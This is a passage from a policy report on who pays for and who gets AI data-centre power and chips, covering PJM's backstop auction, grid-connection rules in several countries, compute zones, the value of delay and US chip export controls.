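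The selection is pay-as-bid, so each winner gets the price it asked for. The average accepted offer, weighted by megawatts, may not exceed $555 per MW-day, so PJM could accept equal amounts of capacity at $500 and $610. Sellers have a reason to ask for more than they need, and the property consultancy CBRE expects some to pad their bids because they must cover any cost overruns on grid upgrades. FERC let PJM skip the usual checks on inflated offers. Even so, paying a high price only to new plants is much cheaper than raising the auction price for every plant in the region.

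If PJM bought all 6,831 MW at $555 per MW per day, the plants would receive about $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years, but a plant that opens in 2032 would collect for only 11 years.

PJM subtracts what the plants earn in the regular auction from the $1.38 billion, so only the remainder, the top-up, is extra cost. In an example from PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), a plant has a backstop price of $250 and the regular auction pays $200, so the top-up is $50. If the regular price were higher than the backstop price, the plant would pay back the difference. With a regular price of $325, the top-up on 6,831 MW would be $230 per MW-day, or about $573 million a year. If the regular price fell back to $28.92, the top-up would be $1.31 billion a year.

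The special rules on who pays cover only the top-up. Customers across PJM pay the other $325 in the ordinary way, so even a perfect rule for the top-up would not meet the governors' aim of making data centres pay the full cost.

PJM first planned to divide the cost of the top-up among utility areas according to their expected growth in large customers. AEP's Ohio area would have paid 22% and a Northern Virginia cooperative's area 19%. Each utility would then have assigned its share to the companies that supply its customers. If a utility did not, PJM would have charged all customers in the area, including households.

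On September 29 FERC accepted the basic design but suspended it until February 28, 2027, National Law Review reports. FERC was concerned that PJM's measure of growth left out data centres already in the baseline forecast, so the wrong areas might pay. It also questioned the collateral that electricity suppliers must post, and who would pay if a utility left PJM.

PJM filed new rules on October 29. PJM would now measure demand growth from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29, and utilities would report how much of that growth comes from large customers. If FERC approves the rules, bidding will open on March 1 and PJM will post results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

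PJM will also recalculate how much it needs, which could be far less than 6,831 MW. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers and that analysts at Jefferies think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW. At that size, the ceiling would fall to about $128 million a year. If the analysts are right, much of the shortfall came from data centres that will open later than expected or not at all, and FERC's delay may have saved customers from 15-year contracts for plants they didn't need. But the capped price for 2028/29, which PJM set using the older forecast, still applies.

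### What reaches household bills

Capacity costs reach households through the rates their suppliers charge. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that in June 2025 New Jersey's utility board called PJM's capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. In 2026/27, Maryland's consumer advocate expects customers of the utility Pepco to pay $2.50 a month more and customers of neighbouring BGE to pay $3.36 a month less after credits.

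In Pennsylvania, the average residential bill rose from $106.03 in 2020 to $166.73 in 2025. Most of that rise probably has causes other than data centres, because the jump in capacity prices took effect only in June 2025. Bowring's $29.4 billion works out at about $110 a year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, and businesses pay part of that.

The backstop could cost households in neighbouring areas very different amounts. Maryland's advocate calculated that PJM's first plan might cost households served by Potomac Edison up to $10.63 a month, and BGE households 39 cents. These estimates assume that households pay the whole cost, and they look high even then. The advocate's total for the two areas is $562.8 million over 15 years, but their combined share of 135.4 MW would cost $411 million at a constant $555 per MW-day, before subtracting any auction revenue.

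Several states have special tariffs for data centres. In July 2025, Ohio regulators required new data centres above 25 MW served by AEP to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had not been serious. Later that year, Virginia approved minimum payments for large customers that cover part of the cost of generation as well as transmission and distribution.

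Such tariffs protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than its operator promised, but they do not hold down the regional auction price. Even if Maryland charged its own data centres for every cost they impose, its households would still pay more because of data centres in Virginia.

The companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge have also promised to protect consumers from price rises caused by large customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). The signatories include utilities such as Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power. The pledge has had some political use, since the Department of Energy cited it when urging PJM to change its cost rules. But it is voluntary, and even a company that keeps it by paying for a new plant can push up the auction price for everyone until the plant opens.

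### Who caused the shortage?

The governors, the Department of Energy and FERC all rely on the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. This is hard to apply to a shared grid. Suppose a region has 100 MW of plants and its homes need 90 MW. A data centre then adds 8 MW of demand, and the owner of an old 8 MW plant closes it. The region is now 6 MW short. Avoiding either change would have prevented the shortage, so each could be said to have caused all of it.

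PJM has the same problem on a larger scale, with 54 GW of closures and 24 GW of abandoned projects. It also has to decide whose demand counts as new. Its forecast already included 10,524 MW of additions for large customers in the summer of 2026, more than it expected them to add over the next two years. Under PJM's rules, growth before that summer doesn't increase an area's share of the top-up, although a data centre that opened in 2025 uses the same plants as one that opens in 2027. CBRE points out that new plants could also lower the auction price for customers in areas that pay nothing towards the top-up.

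Consumer advocates from seven states want a separate auction for data centres, so that data centres' demand doesn't raise the price paid to existing plants. In effect, this would grandfather existing customers by giving them first claim on those plants. On November 25, PJM's board refused to postpone its next regular auction, which opens on December 9. Ohio's consumer advocate and others have since asked FERC to stop the auction (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

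Charging data centres more is still reasonable, but the better argument is that their developers can respond to the higher charge by choosing another region, paying for new supply or pausing some of their computing. Households can do very little. Data centres can also afford it. At $555 per MW-day, a gigawatt of capacity costs $203 million a year, about 2.4% of the yearly cost of the gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model.

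By the same argument, older data centres should pay too, since many of them can also pause work. States could charge every data centre above a certain size for scarce capacity and give a discount to those that accept interruptions. The owners of older sites would object that they invested under different rules. A few years' notice would answer much of that objection and give them time to make their computing more flexible.

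## How do other governments steer where capacity is built?

In most of the United States, no authority ranks data centres by how useful they are or tells developers which region to build in. Several other governments do one or both.

| | Who decides | Main criterion | Capacity involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Two government agencies | Merit, in a competition | 280 MW in two rounds |
| Ireland | Two network operators, under the regulator's rules | Own power supply and a suitable location | No fixed total |
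| Netherlands | Network operators, under the regulator's ranking | Social need | Whatever becomes free |
| Britain | The grid operator and ministers | Readiness, then national strategy | 6 GW wanted by 2030 |
| European Union | The Commission sets aims, member states issue permits | Growth of the total, not particular projects | Three times the present total |
| China | Central planners and local governments | Regional plan | Eight hubs, no fixed total |

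### Singapore's competitions

Singapore has little land and little renewable power of its own. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since released small amounts of capacity by competition, as Koh reports in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (2026). Two government agencies, one for economic development and one for digital media, choose the winners. In July 2023 they awarded about 80 MW to four of more than 20 applicants. They opened a second round in December 2025 and announced on August 21, 2026 that they had awarded 200 MW, again to four of more than 20 applicants.

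Some of the criteria are easy to check. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), winners must get at least half their power from approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and solar panels on a building's walls. Cooling and other overheads may use at most a quarter as much electricity as the computers. The agencies also judge how much a project would help Singapore's research, local companies and standing as an AI hub, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

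Competition seems to have improved the offers. All four winners promised to exceed the minimum environmental requirements, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). But these are still promises, and biomethane and low-carbon hydrogen are scarce and expensive.

It is harder to tell whether the best applicants won, because the agencies' fact sheets include no scores. The four winners, Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, already had 22 data centres in Singapore between them, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Keppel also has 1,900 MW of power plants on Jurong Island, where all four must build. These companies may have written the best proposals, but criteria about commitment to Singapore also favour companies already there.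 Each winner received 50 MW, which prevented one company from taking everything but also meant that an outstanding proposal received no more capacity than the fourth-best.

The winners of the first round have built slowly. The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024) reported that Equinix expected to open its 20 MW site in early 2027, about three and a half years after the award. DayOne, which also won 20 MW in that round, broke ground in July 2025. Singapore controlled total capacity as it intended, but much of what it awarded in 2023 went unused through years of very high demand.

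### Ireland after Dublin filled up

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. Almost all of them are in or around Dublin. In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the two network operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks, to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the electricity system. The law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* explains that the regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one.

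In December 2025, Ireland replaced this with a policy that lets new data centres connect if they bring generators or batteries that match their maximum demand, on site or nearby, and sell that power into the wholesale market. Within six years, the data centres must also get at least 80% of their annual electricity from new Irish renewable projects. The network operators check whether the local grid is congested and make the final decision, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

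Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs at 71% of capacity, the average in Epoch AI's model. It would need 100 MW of generators or batteries. It would also need renewable power averaging 57 MW, which takes about 190 MW of wind turbines if they produce 30% of their maximum output over the year. That is a lot to build, but a company that would otherwise get no connection may well accept it.

The six-year allowance is the weakest part of the policy because a data centre can run on gas from its first day, before its wind farm is built, and the data centre will be hard to switch off if the wind farm never opens. Three environmental groups have challenged the policy because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers argued that its primary role is to keep the supply secure (The Irish Times,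 *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). The judge reserved judgment on November 18.

Rules for new connections don't affect capacity that grid operators have already promised. EirGrid expects data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2034, up from 9.4 TWh in 2025, and its forecast includes only demand already under contract. Data centres' share of Irish electricity would reach 31% even if none connected under the new policy.

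Ireland has now started to limit existing sites too, this time to reduce the risk of blackouts. elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones* reports that on June 6, 2026, a fault at a Dublin substation made data centres cut their demand by about 480 MW at once, or 52%. Since late October, sites on the high-voltage grid have had to stay connected through brief faults. A data centre that cannot do this may get a 24-month exemption, but EirGrid then caps the monthly average demand of the equipment that fails the test, according to Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026). Owners have a good reason to fix that equipment, because doing so lifts the cap.

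### Social need in the Netherlands, strategy in Britain

The Netherlands ranks customers by social need. About 10,000 businesses and institutions were waiting for more power in 2024, when the Dutch energy regulator ended strict first come, first served in congested areas. Network operators now offer any capacity that becomes free to three groups in order:

1. Projects that relieve congestion, such as a battery that charges when the lines have room.
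2. Security and emergency services, including the police and acute hospital care.
3. Basic needs, such as drinking water, schools and housing.

Priority users, including hospitals, are all ahead of ordinary commercial data centres in the queue for grid capacity. But the ranking doesn't free any capacity, so even hospitals have to wait where the power lines are full.

The Dutch government has separate location rules for the largest data centres. In 2022 it restricted those of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW to two areas in the north of the country.

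Britain began by giving priority for grid connections to projects that were ready to build. In December 2025 its grid operator reordered a queue of more than 700 GW of power plants and batteries and prioritised 283 GW. To qualify, a power plant had to be ready to build and needed under the national energy plan. Data centres had to show they were ready, mainly by controlling their land, but did not have to show they were needed. The queue of customers wanting to draw power had already tripled to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, so the land requirement was too easy to meet to decide who should connect first.

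The British government has added the test of need. On October 28, 2026, it published the Data Centre Covenant, under which developers of "strategic" data centres can get help to reach the front of the grid queue. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists five tests that developers must meet. They must pay their fair share of energy costs, invest in the local community, meet high environmental standards, create jobs while favouring British suppliers, and strengthen national security. A ministerial committee will use government powers to move the chosen projects forward. The government thinks Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about three times its current capacity for all kinds of computing.

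The Covenant is too new to have connected any data centres to the grid. The government has not yet defined "strategic", so every large developer has a reason to lobby for a definition that fits its own project. Lawyers say the uncertainty could complicate investment decisions, according to Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*. Officials could avoid some of the lobbying and uncertainty by publishing the definition before they look at any applications.

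Britain also steers projects to particular places. Its AI Growth Zones offer faster planning approval, faster grid connections and discounted electricity. The government hopes to bring connections forward by up to five years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper puts the wait for a grid connection at about three years in Scotland and five or more elsewhere in Britain, so there is a good case for building in Scotland.

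Since January 2026, developers of nationally significant data centres have also been able to seek consent from the national government instead of a local council. This may save time, but opponents can still challenge a project in court. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) cites recent challenges in Buckinghamshire to approvals that relied on developers' voluntary environmental commitments instead of a full assessment. If a judge cancels a permission, the developer may lose more time than the assessment would have taken.

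### Planning by region

China's "East Data, West Compute" programme is the largest attempt to move data centres to where power and land are cheap. In February 2022 the central planning agency and three other government bodies finished approving eight national hubs. Some are near the big coastal cities, while those in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou are further inland, where power is cheap. Planners wanted the inland hubs to take work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage and the training of AI models. They later aimed for the hubs to host more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

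China built data centres faster than it put them to use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that they were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Earlier that year, Chinese media reported that up to 80% of newly built AI capacity was idle. These figures are rough, and demand for AI has grown a great deal since then. They also cover many projects that local governments and speculative investors backed outside the national plan, so the hubs account for only part of the idle capacity.

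Still, the programme shows the danger of planning for only some of what a data centre needs. Local officials could supply land and electricity and report the building as a success, but they could not supply customers or the advanced chips that US export controls keep scarce in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. A 500 MW site without chips or customers ties up equipment that someone else could have used.

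The European Union has a target for total data-centre capacity but leaves much of the rest to its member states. In its 2025 call for evidence on the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission said it wanted to triple the bloc's capacity within five to seven years, make data centres more efficient, and secure European computing for the most critical uses. These aims don't specify whether the next gigawatt should go to Ireland, where the grid is full, or to Finland, where it is less full.

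Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against nearly 75% for the United States. It has been slow with the projects it supports directly. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, but a year later no construction had begun.

### Special compute zones

In a special compute zone, a government would waive some of its usual procedures for AI data centres and their power plants in return for commitments. Think tanks have proposed such zones on both sides of the Atlantic, with different powers and demands.

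The American proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, calls for clusters of at least 5 GW, often on federal land. It relies heavily on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put orders needed for national defence ahead of others. The government would use the act to prioritise orders for turbines and transformers. It would also waive environmental reviews for high-priority sites, use national security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act, and invoke protections for classified information to shield some projects from legal challenges.

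In return, companies would have to defend their AI systems against foreign governments by screening staff, checking incoming equipment for sabotage, and letting a government team try to break in. Tim Fist, who wrote the proposal, argues that companies underinvest in security because each fears falling behind if it spends more than its competitors. Fast permits would compensate them for the extra spending. This is a good argument for attaching conditions to fast permits, though the government could also require the same security of all companies.

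The European version would keep more of the environmental rules but let projects go ahead by default. *AI data centres in Europe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes requiring most EU countries to create at least one zone with 200 MW at first and 500 to 1,000 MW by 2030. Officials would assess the land, preferably an old industrial site such as a closed coal plant, before any company applied. A project that met a published checklist would then go ahead unless someone formally challenged it. Authorities would have 180 days to decide on all permits, and if they missed the deadline, the developer could build. Companies would have to work towards carbon-free power in every hour of the year and publish their water use and emissions. Sites for sensitive work would need stronger security.

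The think tank points to Spain, which simplified environmental approvals for solar farms in 2022 and, by one estimate, halved the time they took. Solar farms are an easier case because they make little noise and add power to the grid instead of drawing hundreds of megawatts from it. How much time the zones would save is also unclear, because the proposal puts the current wait at more than 24 months in one passage and more than 48 in another.

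A more serious problem with automatic approval is that developers have the best chance of avoiding scrutiny where the permitting office has the fewest staff. An office with ten applications and time to examine four would have to let the other six through or refuse them on weak grounds. Governments could fix this by paying for staff out of application fees, or by counting time toward the approval deadline only after an office accepts an application as complete, though the second remedy would give offices an easy way to delay.

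Permit deadlines can't create power lines or turbines, either. A 5 GW American zone supplied by on-site gas turbines would need 6.5 to 8.5 GW of them to allow for breakdowns and maintenance, or roughly 9 to 14% of annual global production. Filling that order first would delay other buyers, including utilities that serve the public. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who favour faster building, also warn that giving some customers priority by law could fail to work as intended. They would rather help manufacturers produce more.

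Residents would also lose out, because they could object only when the government designated a zone, when they might not yet know which companies would come, how loud the buildings would be or how much water they would need. The checklist therefore has to set firm limits on noise and water from the start. Governments would also lose much of their bargaining power once a site was running, because the developer would already have its fast permit but would owe the security and clean power for decades.

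### What is a year's delay worth?

The case for zones and fast lanes depends on how much saving time is worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated this with a financial model of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. Under their main assumptions, the US data centre is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Each change below reduces that value.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543m |
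| Doubling the price of electricity | $441m |
| Opening six months late | $353m |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338m |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172m |
| Opening three months late | $178m |

On these numbers, a developer should be willing to pay twice the American price for electricity if that let it open a year earlier. Tax breaks and cheap power are poor ways to attract such a company, and according to the paper, money spent on subsidising its electricity is probably wasted. That is a fair criticism of the discounts in Britain's growth zones, unless they persuade developers to build where the grid has room.

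The model depends on these assumptions:

- The owner rents out each Nvidia GB200 chip for $10 an hour at first, and less as newer chips appear. Customers use 70% of the capacity.
- The owner replaces the chips every four years. The data centre runs for 12 years and then has a resale value of eight times its average yearly operating earnings.
- Revenue is the same in every country.
- Money received a year later is worth about 6% less, after inflation.
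- The result is an average of two cases. In one, the data centre waits for the grid, and in the other it starts with its own gas generators.

Discounting for a one-year delay explains most of the headline result. At a 6% discount rate, receiving the whole $10 billion a year late reduces its value by $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. The result therefore hardly depends on the details of chips or construction. Delay is so costly only because the project is expected to be very profitable. In the model, 5% more revenue would raise the project's value by about 8.5%, which is more than a year's delay takes away. A Chinese data centre running at 25% of capacity would gain little from opening sooner.

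The model doesn't count the computing that an AI company loses during a delay, which it could have used to train a better AI model before its rivals. That loss may matter more to the company than the costs the model includes, so the $543 million estimate could be far too low.

The time needed to open new capacity varies a lot between countries. The estimates are 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, excluding any delay from the war with Iran, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Confidence is moderate to high for the American estimate and lower for the others, some of which rest on a few projects. The ranking is fragile, since a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth among the ten countries.

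These times exclude the early stage of getting land and planning permission. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value of a year saved, but not to show that faster permits would save one. Suppose a site needs two years for planning permission and six for a grid connection, and the developer pursues both at once. Cutting planning to one year would not make the site open any sooner. Planning reform would not have helped the £2 billion data centre in Essex that Microsoft recently withdrew from, reportedly because the local network might not have supplied enough power until the early to mid-2030s.

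The model also counts only the owner's money. The paper acknowledges that a shorter review could miss pollution or a threat to the water supply, which would harm neighbours. On a full grid, moving one data centre forward a year may push another back a year, so the country may gain less than the owner does. The paper also favours speed as a way to keep AI infrastructure in democracies. Its stated aim is for democracies to build a larger share, not for the whole world to build faster. The case for hurrying reviews is weaker for readers who doubt that this share matters so much.

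The numbers support bargaining more strongly. If a government can bring a 100 MW project forward by a year, that is worth about $540 million to the owner, or $5.4 million per megawatt. The government could ask for $200 million of grid upgrades, clean power and local benefits in return and still leave the company much better off. Singapore and Ireland have made bargains like this. Governments that offer subsidies as well as speed are giving companies two rewards for the same investment.

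### Which criteria did their job?

Allocating capacity by merit has the best record so far, at least for limiting the total and getting commitments from the winners. Singapore released the amount it intended, and companies competed to offer more than the minimum. But its officials have made only eight awards in two rounds, and in the second they took almost five months after applications closed in March to judge about 20 proposals. Texas officials could not compare every request in their much longer queue as carefully, though they could hold a competition for the few largest.

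Requiring developers to show that they are ready to build filters out requests for power. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests for data-centre power when they have to pay. The remaining requests can still exceed the grid's capacity, as they did in Britain.

Social priority is the right rule for police stations and hospitals, because officials can identify them easily and few people would want them to bid against an AI company. The Dutch ranking does this well in principle, but it can only allocate the capacity the grid has to spare. Britain's "strategic" status is more doubtful, because almost any large data centre can claim to help security or growth, and ministers will be judging companies whose investments they also want to announce.

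Regional plans can change where companies build, but China's idle data centres show the risk of choosing locations without checking demand. A plan has to cover power, chips and customers, and it has to start early. Ireland's regulator now wants the state to plan data centre locations and power lines together, but most of the industry has already settled in Dublin.

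## Who decides which developers and countries get AI chips?

A country can have land, power and permits ready for a data centre and still have no chips for it. The few companies that design, make and rent out AI chips choose their customers, but the United States government decides which foreign customers they may supply. Its export rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American software or equipment.

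### How sellers choose their customers

Nvidia designs chips and books their production at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its main foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Nvidia buys memory from the three big suppliers and sells the finished chips largely to cloud companies, which use some themselves and rent out the rest. When output is short, every seller in this chain has to refuse or delay some orders.

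Chip sellers rarely hold auctions. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a factory wants to know that it will still have buyers in three years, so it favours customers who pay in advance or sign long contracts, as Micron's customers do. Such contracts make building new factories less risky, but they leave fewer chips for universities and new companies that arrive later.

Some suppliers and customers also hold shares in each other. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 GW of chips over several years from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. In return AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI made the purchases. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and provide most of its computing, while OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

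Google competes with Anthropic, so it has a motive to deny Anthropic chips, just as incumbents in the spectrum auctions had a motive to deny their rivals spectrum. Google's stake in Anthropic weakens that motive, because Google gains when Anthropic does well. Developers without a large shareholder among the cloud companies lack this protection.

Nvidia has its own reasons not to sell all its chips to the richest buyers. Its top four or five customers have brought in about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Supplying smaller cloud companies makes Nvidia less dependent on customers that are trying to replace it. This may spread chips more widely than an auction would, but only among companies that Nvidia finds useful.

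### Who has the chips now

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google owned the most. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), so the five companies held more than 10 million. These are estimates, and Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the chips.

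The companies that develop the best-known models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the January total, and that Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025. Cloud companies decide how much of their capacity to rent to AI developers and how much to use for their own products, and these decisions are as large as many of the allocation decisions that governments make.

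The United States hosted nearly three-quarters of AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI's count of large clusters, which covered only a fraction of the world's total. American companies own an even larger share than the United States hosts, because they also run data centres abroad.

### A cap for most of the world

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced a rule for dividing advanced chips among countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, wrote the "AI diffusion" rule and put countries into three groups:

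- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit.
- China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places remained under what was close to an embargo.
- Every other country had a cap for the years 2025 to 2027.

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The cap is therefore equivalent to 49,899 H100s, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds to 50,000.

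The cap allowed each country in the middle group only roughly one medium-sized AI data centre in three years, since the same computing power in newer GB200 systems would need a site of about 60 MW. BIS set the same cap for every country in the group, so India could have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

The cap excluded many chips, however. An order for up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward it, which protected most universities and hospitals. A company from the middle group could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict security standards. American and allied cloud companies with the broadest approval could put up to 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% in all of them together. The American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United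 States.

An American cloud company that owned 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed 140,000 of them in Brazil, nearly three times Brazil's cap, and none would have counted toward the cap. Brazilians could then have rented plenty of computing power from an American owner. The cap mainly restricted how much a country's own companies could buy without Washington's approval. This fits the aim that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), which was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

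Within each country, BIS would normally have approved licences until the cap was reached and then refused them. As in a grid queue, a speculative data centre could have used up the cap before a national research centre finished its application, and the country's government would have had no say. The government could, however, have doubled the cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security.

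A fixed cap also loses value quickly in a market that grows this fast. In January 2026, 50,000 H100s were about 0.3% of the world's AI compute. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the number of AI chips is doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, the same 50,000 would be less than 0.1% by the end of 2027. BIS wanted to give companies a predictable three-year plan. It could have raised the cap later, but excluded countries had no assurance that it would.

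### Why the cap never took effect

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

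The strongest complaint was about relations with other countries. The middle group, which faced caps on chips, included Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and several members of NATO and the European Union. Poland was capped while Germany was not, although both belong to the EU's single market. The complaint about innovation is harder to accept, since American developers could still buy as many chips at home as they could get. Nvidia would have lost some customers abroad, but others were waiting to buy.

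Nvidia had objected from the start. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more widely, but some critics had no commercial stake. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule would let a small group of countries dominate the rest, and that it might well have the opposite of its intended effect.

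### Licences, fees and bargains

After the withdrawal, the older rules stayed in force. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company based in China or another embargoed country, wherever that company operated. There was no published cap on the number of chips a country could have. Officials decided individual applications, and the White House could negotiate larger deals.

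The Gulf states benefited most from this. The United Arab Emirates signed an AI agreement with Washington in May 2025. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment was equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s, far more than the old cap for a whole country. In July 2026 BIS let the Emirati government and certain companies receive chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American infrastructure.

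These deals let Washington ask for things it could not ask for under a fixed formula, including money for American data centres. They also favour countries with something to offer. Kenya has no sovereign wealth fund to invest in the United States and no military role comparable to that of the Emirates, but under the diffusion rule both countries would have had the same allowance of 50,000 chips.

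China's treatment changed too. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse, provided that the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

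- the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory speed;
- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times, or divert foundry capacity from one;
- shipments of the product to China will be at most half of those to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own remote customers;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States, if only by sampling.

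The next day, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the country for customers elsewhere. The chips must pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect its share through the tariff. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security.

The 50% limit could prevent Chinese buyers from getting all the H200s they want. They had reportedly ordered more than two million by January, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, so filling all the orders would require selling more than four million to Americans. But American customers are moving to newer chips, and once they stop buying H200s, the limit for China will stop rising.

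### Should American buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to a defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version. The January rule has a similar aim but relies on the exporter's certificate.

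That certificate is hard to check during a shortage. If American customers already wait a year, that is arguably the normal lead time, so an exporter could claim that sales to China delay nobody. The rule explicitly mentions foundry capacity but not memory, which is the tighter constraint.

The Institute for Progress has estimated how much computing power other customers could lose when Nvidia makes H200 chips for China. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's newer B200 contains eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would equip 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so the B200s would provide 1.7 times as much computing power in total. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase production, which is close to the truth for now. In that case, every H200 made for China takes computing power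 from another customer, though not necessarily an American one.

Giving American buyers priority for AI chips also has drawbacks. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, and many of the buyers who would wait longest are in allied countries. A rule that covered all exports, rather than only those to countries of concern, would hurt these allied buyers most. It would also help the five companies that own most of the compute, unless it reserved some chips for smaller American buyers.

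### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS published a new general rule, which took effect three days later and formally repealed the diffusion rule. The new rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy.

Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as a single pool count as one. Operators that already provide this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the exporter knew about any forbidden use.

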